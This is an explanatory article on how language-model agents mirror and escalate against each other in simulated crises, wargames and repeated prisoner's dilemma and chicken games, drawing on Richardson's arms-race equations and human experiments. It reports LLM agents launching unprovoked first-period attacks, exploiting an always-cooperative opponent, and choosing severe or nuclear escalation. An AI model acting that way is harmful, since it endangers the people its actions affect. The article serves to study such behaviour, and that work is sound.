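# Mutual Mirroring and Escalation Between Language-Model Agents in Conflict and Negotiation Simulations

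## What it means for two agents to mirror each other into conflict

A language-model agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that has a role and a goal and chooses moves or writes messages over several turns. Researchers set such agents against each other in simulated crises, in bargaining, and in board games like Diplomacy, where players negotiate in private and then move armies. The agents sometimes escalate, meaning that their moves become more harmful or their messages more hostile over time. An agent mirrors when it answers the other side with a similar move or tone, whatever the cause. Escalation and mirroring often appear together, and it is hard to tell why. An agent may match its opponent because the opponent's moves are in the text it is continuing, or because it has inferred that matching will help it reach its goal.

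In an invented example, two agents govern Arden and Belmar, neighbouring countries that are quarrelling over a strait. On the first turn, Arden bans imports from Belmar and writes that it does so with regret. Belmar bans imports from Arden, seizes two Arden freighters, and writes that Arden has made a mistake. On the third turn, Arden seizes two Belmar freighters, fires missiles at the port where its own freighters are held, and warns that worse may follow. Belmar fires missiles at an Arden port and promises ruin. Each reply repeats the harshest action in the previous move, and the first two replies also add a harsher one.

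### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model does not remember the last turn by itself. Software builds a new prompt each turn, and that prompt contains whatever the agent "knows" about the crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of this setup because it describes a wargame among eight fictional nations and prints the prompts in full.

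The fixed part of the prompt gives the agent the role of foreign-policy and military decision-maker for a nation (Purple in the printed sample) in a world of other AI-controlled nations. The researchers tell the agent that play lasts 14 days and that actions "will have real-world consequences", and they do not mention a simulation. They then list the 27 allowed actions, from waiting to a full nuclear attack, each with a line on its likely effects.

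The other part changes daily. It describes every nation briefly, with ratings for aggression and willingness to use force, and then lists past actions, with each line giving who acted, towards whom, and how. A second language model adds a short account of what those actions led to. The changes in each nation's resources and the day number follow. The agent replies with up to 250 words of private reasoning, then up to three actions and any number of messages. All eight agents choose at the same time, and the software reveals their choices together the next day.

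Agents can mirror each other whether they alternate or move simultaneously, but simultaneous moves delay the copying. Arden and Belmar alternate, so each sees the other's move before choosing. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a tournament of simulated nuclear crises, both sides move simultaneously, and Payne (2026) argues that models must then predict the opponent rather than respond to it. This is true within a turn, but the agents also remember earlier turns, with recent actions weighted most heavily, so an agent inclined to copy can still do it one turn late.

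The larger difficulty is that the prompt mixes material to copy with material to reason from. In the sample from Rivera and colleagues, Purple must choose its actions for day 3, and the record of the first two days lists increases in cyber capacities twelve times and increases in military capacities nine times. Purple increases its cyber capacities. It may have copied the most common entry, or it may have reasoned from the fact that everyone was arming, including its neighbor Orange, which has the top rating for aggression. The action descriptions also give Purple material to reason from. According to its description, for example, a blockade provokes the target into countermeasures. Either explanation would predict Purple's choice.

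### Moves, words and tone

Agents choose their moves from a list, which researchers usually rank as an escalation ladder running from concession to all-out war. The strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known ladder in 1965, with 44 rungs. Payne adapted it to 30 options, from surrender to thermonuclear launch, and showed the models only verbal descriptions, without numbers or ranks. Rivera and colleagues sorted their 27 actions into six classes of severity and also hid the classes from the agents. An action in class *x* scores 2^*x* − 4, which gives −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear use.

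The spacing between classes is a judgement, and it affects how closely a response appears to mirror the action before it. An agent that answers posturing with non-violent escalation goes up one class, as does one that answers a conventional attack with a nuclear one, but the first adds 8 points and the second adds 32. The second agent therefore overreacted four times as badly if we count points, but equally badly if we count classes. Rivera and colleagues also computed their results with two other scoring methods, one of them linear.

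An agent's tone doesn't have to match its actions. Belmar could have sent its missiles with a polite message. An agent might also copy the anger in its opponent's messages without letting it affect its actions, so a study that scores only tone or only actions can miss mirroring in the other.

Several designs separate what agents say from what they do. Payne has each model declare a public signal and choose a private action, and the two need not match. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), an agent plans privately, announces its intended move to the others, hears their announcements and only then chooses. The next round's prompt includes the agent's trust ratings, such as 2 out of 5 for a player who announced one move and made another. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) collects an action, a message and reasoning from each agent every period, and hides the reasoning from the opponent. Agents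 in that game can only attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game, so no agent can answer an attack with another. Any hostility that builds up through mirroring must therefore do so in the messages.

All of these record what agents announce or say alongside what they do. Measuring how hostile the wording is takes a further step, because an announcement such as "I will strike tomorrow" can be a threat, a bluff or a flat statement of fact.

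### Three causes, one reply

Three explanations compete for any case of mirroring.

Copying is mirroring that happens because the other agent's move or words are in view. The test for copying is whether the agent keeps matching when matching brings no benefit. Reciprocity is a rule of returning good for good and harm for harm. An agent may hold that rule as a norm, or adopt it because it expects to benefit. Payoff reasoning is choosing a move for its expected consequences, including the other side's response. Reciprocity adopted for its expected benefit is therefore a product of payoff reasoning, and only reciprocity held as a norm is an alternative explanation.

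Now apply them to Belmar's decision on the fourth turn, just after Arden's missiles have landed.

| Cause | What settles Belmar's move | Belmar's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A missile strike is the latest move on the record | Strikes an Arden port |
| Reciprocity, held as a norm | Harm calls for harm | Strikes an Arden port |
| Payoff reasoning | An unanswered strike would invite another | Strikes an Arden port |

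The transcript would be the same in each case, so we cannot tell what caused the rising hostility from the transcript alone. Ten more turns of retaliation would not help much, because each new strike has the same three possible explanations. To identify the cause, researchers have to vary something that would affect one kind of agent but not another.

### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation around 1950, is the standard tool for making the payoffs explicit. Two players each choose to cooperate (here, hold back) or defect (attack). Suppose that both get 3 points if both hold back and 1 point if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim 0. Each player then scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if both attack for this reason,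 each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have received if both had held back.

In a single round, an agent that reasons from payoffs attacks without provocation, so there is nothing to mirror. When the game repeats, players can reward and punish each other's earlier moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the defence spending of military rivals as a case that the repeated game models better. The most famous strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Because tit-for-tat retaliates, an agent playing against it earns more by always holding back (30 points over ten rounds) than by always attacking (5 + 9 × 1 = 14).

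Restraint is less secure if everyone knows when the game ends. An agent that holds back for nine rounds and attacks in the tenth earns 32, because no eleventh round remains in which to punish it. If both players see this, both attack in the tenth round. Holding back in the ninth then protects nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to the encyclopedia, people in long games of fixed length mostly do not reason this way, except near the end. Still, a designer who writes "day 3 out of 14" into a prompt gives the agent information that could change its choices if it reasons about payoffs, but not if it only copies its opponent.

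Tit-for-tat also shows how easily the causes are confused in the literature. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) describes it as imitating the opponent's previous action. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) treats it as the model case of reciprocity. A calculating agent could adopt it for the 30 points. These are all fair descriptions of what the rule does, but they don't explain why a particular agent follows it.

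An agent that copies its opponent is hardest to distinguish from one that reasons about payoffs when the opponent attacks. Consider a single-round game in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. If the first player attacks, attacking back earns 1 and holding back earns 0, so the copier and the payoff reasoner both attack. If the first player holds back, the copier also holds back and earns 3, while the payoff reasoner attacks and earns 5. The two can be told apart only when the opponent holds back, which is a problem for studies of escalation because most of their data consist of replies to attacks.

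Measures of matching have the same problem. The reciprocity index in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) is how often a model cooperates after the other player cooperated, minus how often it cooperates after the other player defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, for an index of 88.3. GPT-4o scored 48.9. The study classes the Claude model as a "strict reciprocator", but a model that always copied the other player's previous move would score 100.

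Two agents may appear to match each other's moves without reacting to each other at all. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* separates the influence of an agent's own last move from that of its partner's, and finds that the agent's own last move matters more. The partner's influence was positive in four models and negative in one, Qwen. Once both agents are attacking, if each keeps repeating its previous move, they will produce a long run of matched attacks with little reaction to each other.

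A sample prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) lists two actions, the points for each combination, and the past rounds. Action B earns the agent at least 7.9 points and action A at most 4.4, so an agent reasoning from payoffs should play B. The other player chose A in the latest round, so an agent copying that player should play A. But the agent also chose A in that round, so if it plays A again, it could be repeating its own move rather than copying the other player.

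One finding fits poorly with pure copying. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models played the repeated dilemma against 240 classical strategies and showed niceness (not attacking first), provocability (hitting back) and generosity (letting some offences pass). An agent that always copies its opponent's last move is never generous. An agent that copies imperfectly might look generous by accident, though, so this is only weak evidence against pure copying.

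### Why the cause matters

Suppose Belmar returns the freighters on the fourth turn and holds its fire from then on. If Arden is a copier, it should become peaceful too, because it repeats the latest moves on the record and those are now peaceful. The same should happen if Arden holds reciprocity as a norm, since Belmar is now treating it well.

A payoff reasoner may do the opposite. Against an opponent that never retaliates, ten rounds of holding back earn 30 points and ten rounds of attacking earn 50. Belmar's patience has removed the threat of retaliation, which was the only reason to hold back. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) contains an example. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, faced an opponent that always cooperates, though its prompt named neither the game nor the opponent's strategy. In round 14, the researchers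 estimated after each sentence of the model's reasoning how strongly it believed it was facing such an opponent and how likely it was to defect. Once the belief had settled, the likelihood of defecting rose sharply. A copier that had seen thirteen rounds of cooperation should have cooperated again, but this is only one game and doesn't show how often this happens.

Changing a payoff reasoner's incentives or beliefs can stop it from attacking. A penalty of 3 points on every attack would change the incentives enough, because a lone attack would then earn 2 points where holding back earns 3, and attacking an attacker would earn −2 where holding back earns 0. It may also be enough to convince the agent that its opponent plays tit-for-tat, since constant attack would then earn 14 points rather than 50. Neither change should have much effect on a copier, which does not choose its moves by counting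 points. An opponent that retaliates restrains the payoff reasoner but gives a copier more attacks to repeat.

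## When matching each other's moves raises hostility and when it does not

An agent that only copies attacks does not make them more severe, even when it has more of them to copy. Arden and Belmar escalated from import bans to missiles because each also added a harsher action to the moves it repeated. If they had only repeated each other's last move, they would still be banning imports. A small model separates the two behaviors and shows how much of each it takes for a crisis to escalate out of control.

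### Own push and reaction slope

Suppose we can place every move on a scale of hostility where 0 means peace. Write *x*(*t*) for Arden's level on turn *t* and *y*(*t*) for Belmar's, and let each side set its next level by looking at the other's current one:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* + *b* · *y*(*t*)

*y*(*t* + 1) = *a* + *b* · *x*(*t*)

The constant *a* is the hostility an agent would show even if it did not react to the other side. The multiplier *b*, the agent's reaction slope, is how many steps its next move rises when the other side's last move was one step higher, all else equal.

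An exact copier has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If Arden and Belmar both copy exactly, starting at 10 and 30, they swap levels every turn and neither goes above 30. Exact copying can keep repeating the harshest move made so far, but it can't produce a harsher one.

If the slope stays at 1 and both sides have an own push of 2, two agents that start at 10 go to 12, 14, 16 and so on, because each adds 2 to whatever it has just received. With a slope above 1, hostility rises by more each turn, even without a push. At *b* = 1.2 and *a* = 0, the same two agents go from 10 to 12, 14.4 and 17.3, and their hostility doubles about every four turns. It grows without limit or until it reaches the top of the ladder. If they started at 0, they would stay there, because they would have no hostility to react to.

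Hostility settles when the slope is below 1. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.8, agents that start at peace rise to hostility levels of 10, 18 and then 24.4. The steps shrink as both sides approach 50, where the rule leaves hostility unchanged (10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50). Agents that start at 90 come down to 50. The resting level is *a*/(1 − *b*), which rises steeply as the slope nears 1. Raising *b* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it to 100.

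Hostility can settle even when one side overreacts, if the other responds weakly enough. A one-step rise by Arden comes back to it two turns later, multiplied by both sides' slopes, so hostility settles if the product of the slopes is below 1. For example, if Arden answers every step with one and a half steps and Belmar answers every step with half a step, the product is 0.75. If each side also has its own push of 10, Arden ends up at 100 and Belmar at 60. In self-play, the same model runs both sides, so an overreacting model has no calmer partner.

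All these numbers depend on the scale used to score moves. Suppose an agent in Rivera and colleagues' wargame always responds one severity class above its opponent's last move. If we count classes, the agent has a slope of 1 and an own push of 1, so it escalates steadily. In the study's points, each reply scores twice the previous move plus 4, so the same agent has a slope of 2 and an own push of 4, and its escalation looks explosive. A slope above 1 means little unless we know how the study spaced its severity classes.

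### Richardson's arms race

This is a turn-by-turn version of a much older model. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what became of them. In the notation of a set of lecture notes, *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, they are:

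d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the arms levels of two nations, though Smith notes that we can also read them as levels of hostility. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each nation reacts to the other's arms. The fatigue coefficients *α* and *β* measure how much the burden of its own arms holds each nation back. The grievance terms *g* and *h* are positive when a nation is dissatisfied and negative when it is content.

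Richardson's nations adjust the level they already have, while the agents above choose a fresh level every turn, but both models settle at the same levels. When Arden's arms stop changing, *x* = *g*/*α* + (*k*/*α*) · *y*. Here Arden's own push is grievance divided by fatigue, and its reaction slope is reaction divided by fatigue. Richardson's condition for a stable balance, *αβ* > *kl*, means that the product of the two nations' slopes is below 1.

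Richardson also considered nations that react to the gap between the other side's arms and their own. The slope in that version is below 1 whenever there is some fatigue, so a nation that only wants to draw level can't cause a runaway race. He thought such rivalry had some effect but rejected it as a full account because arms races do occur.

In the unstable case, two agents can escalate even when neither wants to fight. Suppose both are content but react strongly, with *a* = −2 and *b* = 1.2. If they start at 8, they calm down to 7.6 and then 7.1. If they start at 12, they go to 12.4, then 12.9, and keep climbing. Richardson believed that people often blame aggressive intentions for what is really defensiveness, which in these terms means mistaking a high slope (*b*) for a high own push (*a*).

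Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four budgets together rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients and added their equations together. The combined equation predicts a straight line when the yearly increase in the total is plotted against the total. His four data points fell very close to a line with a slope of 0.73 per year. If the model is right, reaction therefore outweighed fatigue. The line gives zero growth at about £195 million, a tipping point that the alliances had only just passed in 1909.

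The impressive fit doesn't show that either alliance reacted to the other. Since Richardson added the budgets together, he would have found the same line if each alliance had ignored the other and expanded under its own momentum. Smith notes that exponential growth can also come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, or from both countries responding to a third. Later researchers estimated the reactions directly, and most surveys of their work find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

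A country's arms spending in one period strongly predicts its spending in the next, and language-model agents can likewise keep repeating their own last move. Researchers who estimate reaction slopes from agents' transcripts without accounting for this will mistake some of the repetition for reaction. We can add a term *c* · *x*(*t*) for the repetition, and the resting level then becomes *a*/(1 − *b* − *c*).

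Even an accurate slope doesn't show whether a response is reflexive or calculated, because both can produce the same slope. Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which sounds like copying. But Smith points out that in 1975 Michael Intriligator derived equations of the same type from optimal strategies in a nuclear war.

### How copying becomes a ratchet

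Exact copying is fragile, and small departures from it can turn two copiers into a ratchet that moves up easily and rarely comes down.

Random accidents, which Payne built into the nuclear-crisis simulation, are the simplest way hostility can rise between agents that only copy each other's moves. Suppose one move in ten lands 5 steps higher than the agent intended. The other agent copies the move it received, so the extra 5 steps persist and the next accident adds to them. On average, hostility rises half a step per turn, as if each agent added 0.5 steps to every move it copied.

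Misreading the other side has a similar effect. If an agent means to copy exactly but reads every move as 3 steps more hostile than it was, its own push is 3. If it reads every move as 20% more hostile, its slope is 1.2, and two such agents will escalate faster and faster while each believes it is only matching the other. *A Motivational-Perceptual Model of the Conflict Escalation Process* is an undated diagram of this loop between two countries. Each exaggerates the other's desire for power, feels more threatened and behaves more aggressively, which gives the other more to exaggerate.

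Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, found that people escalated even when they were trying to match each other's force. Pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's left index fingers, after a motor started the exchange by pressing on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. The researchers told each person to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose in all six pairs, by an average of 38% per turn. After eight turns it had risen by 3.2 newtons, to more than ten times the starting force.

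To find out why, the researchers tested 12 more people alone. A motor pressed on each person's left finger, and the person had to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with the right one. People consistently pressed too hard, but they were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor instead. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain discounts sensations it can predict from its own movements, so a self-made push feels about half as strong as the same push from outside. Compared with using the joystick, pressing directly raised the intercept of people's responses by 0.53 newtons and the slope by 49%. In the model, the misperception increased both own push and reaction slope.

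Nobody in this experiment gained anything by pressing harder, so force can escalate without payoff reasoning. But it may not have kept rising. *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force* (Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet, 2016) tested stronger pushes, of up to 10 newtons, and had people feel and return them with the same finger. People who did this alone with a robot returned too much force when the push was below about 2 newtons and too little when it was above. That corresponds to a positive own push and a slope below 1, so two such people should settle near 2 newtons wherever they start. Sixteen pairs separated by a curtain did roughly that. The pairs in the earlier experiment started at 0.25 newtons, far below that level, so their force could only rise.

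Wargames that open in peacetime have the same limitation. A rise in hostility over the first few turns is as consistent with a slope of 0.5 as with a slope of 1.2. To tell the two apart, researchers would also need to start some games at a high level of hostility and see whether the agents de-escalate.

Matching can also reduce force over an exchange. When Takagi and colleagues seated another 15 pairs face to face, 22 of the 30 people pressed back much too weakly and the exchanges faded. In each pair, either both people did this or neither did. The experiment could not show whether the cause was the partner's gaze, how close the partner was, or visible signs of how the push felt.

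An agent may also match every increase in hostility and ignore every decrease. Two such agents stay at the highest level already reached unless one of them escalates by accident. Accidents push hostility up over time, because the agents match the accidental increases and ignore the accidental decreases. If the agents instead copied each other exactly, and accidental increases and decreases were equally common, hostility would rise and fall without a trend.

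In *Social Conflict*, the social psychologist Dean Pruitt (2007) gives reasons why people get stuck like this. He describes a conflict spiral as a vicious circle in which each side escalates in response to the other's latest escalation. At a Kentucky coal mine, miners held 27 wildcat strikes between 1978 and 1980. Management fired miners and took the union to court, and 115 miners spent a night in jail. Bomb threats, sabotage and theft followed, and miners began bringing guns to work in their cars. Each hostile act adds a grievance to the other side's list, so in Pruitt's account each side's own push grows as the conflict goes on. Trust breaks down, hostile attitudes become group norms, and some people gain a stake in keeping the conflict going. Pruitt calls these structural changes, and they can keep a conflict highly escalated.

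The parties may not notice the spiral. Each tends to see the other as the aggressor and itself as the defender, as Ronald Reagan did when he said the Russians were racing and the United States was simply trying to keep up. Sometimes one side really is the aggressor. Carnegie Mellon University's *Three Conflict Escalation Models* (2011), a set of teaching diagrams, includes a contender-defender model, in which one party turns to heavier tactics because the other does not yield. If the defender matches each move, the record will look much like a spiral, although only the contender is driving the escalation.

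Pruitt also observes that most escalation sequences subside fairly quickly, and people can match each other without escalating at all. In *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict*, partners chose how strong a blast to give each other over successive rounds of a game. Strong blasts tended to follow strong blasts (a correlation of 0.44), but blasts did not get stronger over time, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Pooling aggressive couples with gentle ones could explain some of that correlation, but the researchers also saw the matching within individual couples.

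Pruitt and Nowak (2014), in *Attractor landscapes and reaction functions in escalation and de-escalation*, use an S-shaped reaction function, which can explain why some conflicts die out and others escalate. The slope, which measures how much one side's hostility rises with the other's, is shallow at low levels of hostility, steep in the middle and shallow again at the top. A mild provocation dies out because the slope there is below 1. A provocation strong enough to reach the steep part moves both sides to a higher stable level of hostility, and only a large concession will bring them back. When the paper came out, researchers had not yet developed laboratory tasks to test this. If language-model agents react the same way, a single average slope for a whole game would hide the tipping point.

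### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

Many controlled games offer only two moves, so hostility can increase only in how often the players attack. Accidents do lasting damage in these games too. Suppose Arden and Belmar both play tit-for-tat, and Arden attacks by mistake. In the next round, Belmar retaliates while Arden holds back, copying Belmar's previous move. The two then take turns attacking until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is as likely to leave both attacking every round as it is to restore peace, and the constant attacks also last until the next mistake.

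Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) show in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* that two tit-for-tat players who make errors spend, in the long run, a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes. Each player therefore cooperates only half the time and earns the average of the four payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that average is 2.25 points per round, compared with 3 if both always cooperated.

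The model shows why this holds for any error rate, however small. Let *x* and *y* now stand for the probability of attacking, and let *e* be the chance that a player does the opposite of what it intended. A tit-for-tat player attacks with probability *e* + (1 − 2*e*) · *y*. Its own push is *e* and its slope is 1 − 2*e*, so the resting level is *e*/(2*e*), or one half. The error rate affects only how quickly the players reach that level. With errors in 1% of moves, they cooperate 88% of the time in round 14, the last round of Rivera and colleagues' wargame, and 68% of the time in round 50. With errors in 10% of moves, they cooperate only 52% of the time by round 14.

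Forgiveness repairs the damage by lowering the slope. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after cooperation and, with a fixed probability *q*, after an attack, which multiplies the slope by 1 − *q*. If both players forgive one attack in three and make errors in 1% of moves, the slope drops from 0.98 to 0.65, and they attack in about 3% of rounds instead of 50%. Forgiving one attack in ten reduces attacks to 8.5% of rounds.

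Too much forgiveness, however, gives an agent that reasons about payoffs an incentive to attack. One attack on a cooperating player gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If the victim retaliates in the next round and the attacker has returned to cooperating, the attacker loses 3 points (0 instead of 3). Attacking therefore lowers the attacker's expected score once the chance of retaliation is above two thirds, so a player in a long game can safely forgive up to one attack in three.

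Another rule, win-stay, lose-shift, also ends the feud. A player repeats its move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. After Arden's accidental attack, Arden has earned 5 and attacks again, while Belmar has earned 0 and switches to attacking. Both then earn 1, and both switch back to peace. As Imhof and colleagues note, this works when the players move simultaneously but not when they alternate. A quick return to peace after an accident is therefore evidence against exact copying, but it could come from forgiveness, as in generous tit-for-tat, or from attention to payoffs, as in win-stay, lose-shift.

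People also do better with a forgiving partner. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, had participants play 53 rounds in which they could give up to 10 coins to a partner, who was in fact a computer program. Every coin was worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. In some conditions, the computer removed two coins from a gift in eight of the rounds without telling the receiver. The 184 participants in the analysis reacted very differently depending on how the program treated them:

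| Program's rule | Average gift without accidents | Average gift with accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Return what the participant gave | 7.63 coins | 4.60 to 5.47 coins |
| Return one coin more | 6.77 coins | 6.30 to 6.81 coins |

Accidents significantly reduced giving only under strict tit-for-tat. The extra coin amounts to an own push of −1, which was enough to offset the accidents. With accidents, participants who faced strict tit-for-tat also rated their partner as less kind and generous, even though the researchers had told them that choices would sometimes change by chance. Van Lange and colleagues had expected people to read accidents as bad intentions, and these ratings fit that explanation. One accident can therefore lead to the second problem, overestimating the other side's hostility.

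### Dividing the rise into shares

Suppose a researcher has measured that both agents have an own push of 10 and a reaction slope of 0.8, of which copying contributes 0.5 and payoff reasoning 0.3. Even with all these measurements, there is no single answer to what percentage of the escalation is due to copying.

| What the agents react from | Slope | Both sides settle at | Rise above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
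| No reaction | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Payoff reasoning alone | 0.3 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Copying alone | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Both | 0.8 | 50 | 40 |

Of the 40-step rise in hostility, copying alone produces 10 steps and payoff reasoning alone produces 4.3. The remaining 25.7 steps appear only when both causes are present. For example, Belmar may copy a threat that Arden chose through payoff reasoning, and Arden may then use payoff reasoning to choose a reply.

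The percentage of the rise attributed to copying therefore depends on the comparison. Adding copying to agents that don't react raises hostility by 10, which is 25% of the full rise. Removing copying from agents that both copy and reason about payoffs lowers hostility from 50 to 14.3, which is 89% of the rise. Removing payoff reasoning instead eliminates 75% of the rise. A developer who hopes to train copying out of a model needs the 89% figure, while someone asking whether copying is dangerous by itself needs the 25% figure. Averaging these two figures gives copying a 57% share, and the same method gives payoff reasoning 43%, so the shares add up to 100%. But neither average predicts the result of any actual experiment.

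The share of the rise due to copying could also differ between a short wargame and a long one, even with the same agents. If both agents start at peace, copying alone accounts for 63% of the rise above 10 on the second turn and 52% on the third, and its share then falls towards 25%.

The sources of an agent's reply are easier to separate when the opponent is replayed, meaning that its moves come from a fixed record. If the recorded moves are at level 50, the agent also replies at 50, with 10 from its own push, 25 from copying and 15 from payoff reasoning. Copying therefore accounts for 62.5% of the 40 points that are a reaction to the opponent. But this measures a single reply, without the amplification between live agents. Removing copying lowers the reply to the record from 50 to 25, whereas two live agents without copying would settle at 14.3. If only Arden stopped copying in a live game,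 Arden would settle at 17.1 and Belmar at 23.7, so changing one agent would calm both.

These calculations also assume that payoff reasoning raises hostility, but it may lower it, for example when an agent backs down because it expects a harsh reply to reduce its payoff too much. If payoff reasoning contributed −0.2 to the slope and copying still contributed 0.5, the two sides would settle at 14.3, compared with 20 from copying alone. Copying alone would then produce more than twice the observed rise.

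## Repeated games that separate copying from reasoning about payoffs

In a game with two moves and stated payoffs, researchers can predict what a copier and a payoff reasoner would each do, and then set up situations in which the two would act differently. The table lists four ways to do this, with the predictions for each. The first three use a prisoner's dilemma, and the last uses chicken, a related game with different payoffs.

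| Test | Copying | Reciprocity, held as a norm | Payoff reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the payoffs, keep the history | Same move | Same move | Move changes if another one now pays better |
| Change the history, keep the payoffs | Move follows the history | Move follows the history | In the last round, attacks whatever the history |
| Replay a fixed record and tell the agent so | Repeats the recorded moves | May lapse, with nobody there to repay | Attacks in every round |
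| Play chicken, with an attack expected in the last round | Attacks | Attacks | Yields |

The payoffs include anything that changes what a move is worth, such as how long the game will last. Changing them can separate a payoff reasoner from a copier only if it makes a different move better. Otherwise, neither has a reason to change its play.

An agent that reasons about payoffs may respond to a change in the history just as a copier does, because it uses the history to predict the other side's next move. Changing the history therefore separates the two only when that prediction can't affect the choice. In the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, attacking earns more whatever the other side does, so a payoff reasoner attacks whether the previous nine rounds were peaceful or violent, while a copier attacks only if they were violent.

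Replacing one of two live agents with a replay of fixed moves removes the feedback between them, but the remaining agent still has a reason to punish attacks if it believes its opponent is live. Researchers therefore have to tell the agent that its opponent's moves are fixed.

### The game of chicken

Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma turns it into chicken. If both sides hold back, each still gets 3, and a lone attacker still gets 5. But the victim of a lone attack now gets 1, and two attackers get 0 each, so a fight is the worst outcome for both.

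If Belmar expects Arden to attack, holding back earns 1 and attacking earns 0, so a payoff reasoner holds back. If Belmar expects Arden to hold back, attacking earns 5 and holding back earns 3, so a payoff reasoner attacks. In a single round of chicken, a payoff reasoner therefore does the opposite of what it expects from the other side, whereas a copier repeats the move it last saw the other side make. Chicken is useful for studying escalation because replies to attacks distinguish copying from payoff reasoning, which they don't in the prisoner's dilemma.

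If Belmar is unsure what Arden will do and thinks it will attack with probability *p*, attacking earns Belmar 5(1 − *p*) on average and holding back earns 3(1 − *p*) + *p*. Attacking is better only when *p* is below two thirds. Belmar therefore switches from attacking to holding back as Arden becomes more likely to attack, so its reaction slope is negative.

When more rounds remain, fighting back can be rational because it builds a reputation. Suppose Arden will keep attacking until Belmar resists. If Belmar yields in each of ten remaining rounds, it scores 10. If it fights back once, it scores 0 in that round, but if Arden then holds back for good, Belmar can score 3 in each of the other nine, or 27 in total. If resistance fails, Belmar goes back to yielding and has lost only 1 point. One attempt is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1 in 18. With two rounds left, the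 chance must be above 1 in 2, and in the last round fighting back can only lose Belmar a point. Attacking an attacker in chicken therefore shows that something other than payoffs is driving an agent only if no rounds remain and the agent has understood the payoffs.

### Wars that begin with no attack to copy

Agents can go to war even when they have almost nothing to copy. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Maxim Chupilkin ran 320 games in which agents chose simultaneously between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking a peaceful opponent was best, then mutual restraint, then mutual attack, then holding back while the other side attacked. This ranking makes the game a prisoner's dilemma rather than a game of chicken.

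In the baseline condition, two agents played without knowing the number of periods, and the software stopped every game after ten. Each of the other conditions made one change by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there were exactly ten periods, or letting them exchange public messages. Each model played 20 games per condition. The table shows how many ended in war.

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
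|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first period and the other began in the second, an average of 0.02 peaceful periods before war. In the first-period wars, neither agent had seen the other act before choosing to attack, so these wars reflect the agents' own inclination to attack rather than a reaction to the other agent.

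Both agents attacked in 27 of the 52 wars. Chance explains this number, though it could look like mirroring from the moves alone. If two agents running on the same model each decided independently, at the attack rate that would produce that model's share of wars, we would expect about 26 double attacks.

The same reasoning explains part of the effect of adding a third agent, since three agents have more chances than two to start a war. If each agent had attacked at its baseline rate, about 71% of the three-agent games would have ended in war. The actual figure was 81.3%, and most of the difference comes from Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline but started wars in six of its 20 three-agent games.

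Telling the agents when the game will end is a version of the payoff test. In the first period there is no history to copy, whether or not the agents know the end. As in the ordinary repeated dilemma, a payoff reasoner that knows the end can work backwards from the last period and conclude that it should attack in the first. All 80 games with a known end went to war, 60 of them in the first period. One Gemini agent wrote that it would "use backward induction" and then worked through the argument from period 10. A copier would have no reason to respond to the known end, so this is good evidence that something other than copying can cause a war.

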